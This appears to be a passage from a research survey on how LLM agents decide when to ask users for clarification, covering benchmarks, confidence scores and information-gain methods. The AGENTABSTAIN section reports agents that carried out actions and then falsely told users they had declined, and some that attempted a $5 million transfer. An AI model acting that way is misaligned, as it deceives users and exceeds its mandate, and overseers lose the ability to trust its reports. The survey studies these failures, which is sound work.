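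A 50% probability of cancelling the June booking could mean that the user is equally likely to want either flight cancelled, or that the user clearly described one flight and the agent can't work out which booking matches. The agent needs to ask the user only in the first case.

This is a good argument against relying on a single score, but it doesn't show that the sources can't be measured separately. Input clarification ensembling already separates them for questions by fixing the interpretation and checking how much the answers still vary. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that numbers are still useful when a program reads them, as in a gate.

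In a long task, calibrated scores for each step don't give a calibrated score for the whole. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right. The whole task succeeds about 60% of the time if the errors are independent, but 95% of the time if they always occur together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all the steps hid overconfidence late in the task.

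### Stating doubt about the request separately

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has an agent state two numbers at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its *request uncertainty*. A rating of 0 means that the goal has exactly one interpretation, 0.5 that the user probably has a preference they didn't mention, and 1 that critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and states its *action confidence*, or how likely that action is to make progress. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

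The two comparison agents state only action confidence. One discards the number after each step, and the other keeps it in its history. Both are prompted to ask for clarification when a goal is ambiguous, but the request isn't triggered by a confidence score.

Matsnev tested all three on an online shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks for each combination of agent, model and setting. Half the tasks had details removed, which left goals such as "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about one of these, it received the full goal. The table gives F1 for asking on the underspecified tasks, in the order confidence discarded, confidence kept, and two numbers:

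| Model | Online shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 / 0.18 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.09 / 0.38 / 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 / 0.17 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.57 / 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 / 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.24 / 0.72 |

The separate rating raised F1 in nine of ten cases. But an agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of 0.67, because half its questions would be justified and it would ask whenever a question was needed. Only GLM-4.7 beat that score on the shop tasks. Averaged over the five models, the new agent chose correctly between asking and not asking on 49% of shop tasks, no better than chance, and on 68% of household tasks.

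The best threshold also depended on the model. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, but GPT-5.1 then asked about only 4% of underspecified household tasks, down from 48%.

Asking for more self-assessment may also distract an agent from its task. DeepSeek completed 54% of household tasks when it discarded its confidence and 23% when it stated both numbers. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and found agents that spent most of their reasoning debating whether the goal was clear. But across all models and benchmarks, success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

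On ordinary household tasks, multiplying GPT-5.1's stated confidence in each action across all the steps predicted success with an AUROC of 0.91, but replacing every confidence with a random number gave 0.92, and using only the number of steps gave 0.96. Failed attempts had more steps, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with each step, so the product can predict failure even when the confidences are uninformative.

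### Choosing questions by information gain

A system can also choose a question by how much it expects to learn from the reply. Deng and colleagues start from the *expected information gain* of a question $Q$ about the user's goal $G$, given the conversation $x$:

$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x, Q, A)\bigr]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the goal, and the average runs over the possible replies $A$.

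Suppose the user has a June booking and a July booking, and could want the money back on a card or as a voucher. That makes four possible goals. If they are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Here is what different questions would gain:

| Question | Goals left after the reply | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the June flight or the July one? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Is it the June flight, with a refund to your card? | 1 after "yes", 3 after "no" | 0.81 bits |
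| Which flight, and card or voucher? | 1 | 2 bits |
| Do you want to cancel a flight? | 4 | 0 |

For the second question, "yes" has a probability of 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty, while "no" has a probability of 3/4 and leaves $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the information gain is 0.81 bits.

Unlike information gain, the value-of-information calculation includes how bad each mistake would be. Asking "Card or voucher?" also gains 1 bit, but cancelling the wrong flight is much worse than paying the refund in the wrong form.

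Real goals are too varied to list, so Deng and colleagues use an approximation in training, where they know the user's true goal $G^*$. If that goal is a text of $L$ tokens, the reward for a question is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\bigr]$$

In the flight example, with base-2 logarithms and no division by $L$, the reward for the second question is 2 bits if it names the true goal, because that goal's probability rises from 1/4 to 1. Otherwise the true goal's probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the reward is 0.42 bits. The average is again 0.81 bits, so this reward equals the information gain on average if the model updates its beliefs correctly. The reward is 0 for not asking and negative for a question that makes the true goal look less likely.

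They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B as a separate "clarifier" that reads the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the user something. During training, a simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so vague questions earned little. The training data came from 500 online-retail dialogues, and the tests used 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the results when Qwen3-8B was the agent:

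| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the reply only | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but full instructions from the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The trained clarifier recovered almost all of the success lost to vague instructions. But the agent still failed 82% of tasks even with full instructions, so missing information explains only a small part of its failures. The tests are also small, so a gain of 3 percentage points on 50 airline tasks is only one or two tasks.

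The average gain over all five agents was 3.7 percentage points, but training the clarifier didn't always add much. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 39.7% of tasks with the trained clarifier and 39.6% with an untrained Qwen3-8B one. The trained clarifier did lead to fewer interruptions, 0.7 per task instead of 2.7.

### Tasks where the agent should not act

In AGENTABSTAIN, the benchmark of paired tasks described earlier, Liu and colleagues change one thing in the instruction, the tools or the environment to create the version where the agent should hold back. The table shows how often agents got both versions right in each of the eight scenarios, averaged over the 17 models:

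| Reason not to act | When the agent can notice it | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools can't do the task | Before acting | 67% |
| A tool fails | During the task | 56% |
| A risk emerges | During the task | 55% |
| A parameter is missing | Before acting | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | Before acting | 39% |
| The stakes are high | Before acting | 36% |
| Constraints conflict | Before acting | 33% |
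| Evidence conflicts | During the task | 28% |

The missing parameters and ambiguous actions most resemble the underspecified questions in earlier sections. Agents handled these two cases worse than missing or broken tools, perhaps because an ambiguous request, unlike a tool failure, doesn't produce an error message.

Agents more often act when they shouldn't than fail to act when they should. On average, they correctly acted on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and correctly held back on 59.1% of the others. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 91.7% and 43.6%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Being good at a task didn't help a model recognise when not to do it. In most models, acting correctly on the version of a task that called for action went with a slightly lower chance of holding back on the paired version that didn't.

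The failures also differ in how much harm they do. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but didn't explain the problem. In 19.7%, it went ahead without any objection. In the worst failure, at 2.6%, it carried out the action and then told the user it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

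Agents were about as likely to refuse or ask on tasks involving actions that would change something (63%) as on tasks that only required a report (62%). When the problem appeared during a task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent, so more searching wouldn't have prevented those failures.

### Underspecified coding tasks

Coding agents face the same choice when a specification leaves something out. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human. Agents have to resolve every gap to complete a task. The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps the agents asked about:

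| Model and task type | Full information | Has to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

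The fall in completed tasks makes agents seem to miss gaps more often than they do. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four independent gaps would find all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks, close to Claude's 39% on databases. The last column is therefore the better measure of how often agents notice gaps, and it is low for every model on programming tasks.

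Many gaps in an agent's information become visible only after it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that checks whether it has enough information only at the start would miss most of them.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, compared ways of deciding what to ask before writing a program. One baseline, ClarifyGPT, samples several programs from the same specification and asks about differences in what they do. CONTRA goes through each possible question instead:

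1. The model lists many possible questions and drops any that are irrelevant or that the specification already answers.
2. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and generates three programs for each answer.
3. It runs all six programs on the same inputs. The question survives if the two groups give different results on at least one input, where a group's result counts only if two of its three programs agree.
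4. After each reply from the user, the model checks which of the surviving questions still matter.

These are the averages for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Precision is the share of questions that matched a needed one, and recall is the share of needed questions that the agent asked:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
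| A second agent reviews the decision | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Disagreement among sampled programs (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

Plain disagreement between programs did badly because programs can differ through a bug as well as through ambiguity. Agreement among sampled answers is a poor guide to ambiguity for the same reason. CONTRA's comparison ties each difference to a particular question, much as input clarification ensembling does. With GPT-5-mini, the check after each reply mattered more than running the programs. Leaving out the check lowered F1 from 35.4% to 26.7%, while not running the programs lowered it to 32.6%. Even the full method missed most of the needed questions.

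The second agent in the table comes from *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026). In that paper's tests on underspecified software problems, a single agent solved 61.2%. A system with a separate agent for detecting missing information solved more and closed the gap with agents that had full specifications. The separate agent helped much less in Fang and colleagues' comparison, so its benefit seems to depend on the tasks.

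The timing of a question matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a long task. Clarifying an input, such as which data to use, stayed useful until about halfway. After that, asking about anything gave worse results than never asking. An agent can therefore be equally likely to fail at two points in a task, even though a question would help at only one of them. Lin and colleagues use this argument to support estimating the benefit of stepping in as well as the risk of failure.

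### How often deployed agents ask

Laboratories publish little about how often their agents stop to ask. The main source is Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and humans interrupted in 7.1%. These percentages don't appear in the text of Anthropic's report.

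Anthropic also had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped, in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude asks more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, though it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The increase is weak evidence either way, because complex tasks involve more decisions, and an agent that asked at random once in every hundred decisions would also ask more often on them.

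### Stated, sampled and internal signals in agents

Few of these results involve internal signals. Matsnev's agents rely on numbers they state, and CONTRA relies on sampled programs. Deng and colleagues use token probabilities only in training, to calculate the reward. AGENTABSTAIN and HiL-Bench score what agents do and don't measure confidence.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to two familiar obstacles: hidden token probabilities and the computation needed for sampling, which grows with every step of a task. It also cites a lack of benchmarks detailed enough to test uncertainty within a task.

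Some researchers have used internal signals for related decisions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains a linear probe on hidden states to predict whether the agent needs a tool, then writes the start of the agent's reply to match the prediction. This gave a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than prompting alone or having the agent reason first. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses a probe at the last token of a tool call to predict whether the call is wrong. A system could use such a probe to block a bad call before it runs. Neither probe predicts whether the user has left out information the agent needs.

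An agent can also respond to a low-confidence step by trying again instead of asking the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* does this with signals available through commercial interfaces and reports better task success. Trying again can fix a coding mistake but can't supply a requirement that only the user knows.

No study appears to have compared stated confidence, sampled answers, token probabilities and a hidden-state probe in the same live agent to see which best decides when to ask. Fang and colleagues come closest among studies of agents, but they compare only a model's own decisions with methods based on sampled programs. Kamiński and colleagues compared a probe used as a gate with prompts, but in conversations without tools.
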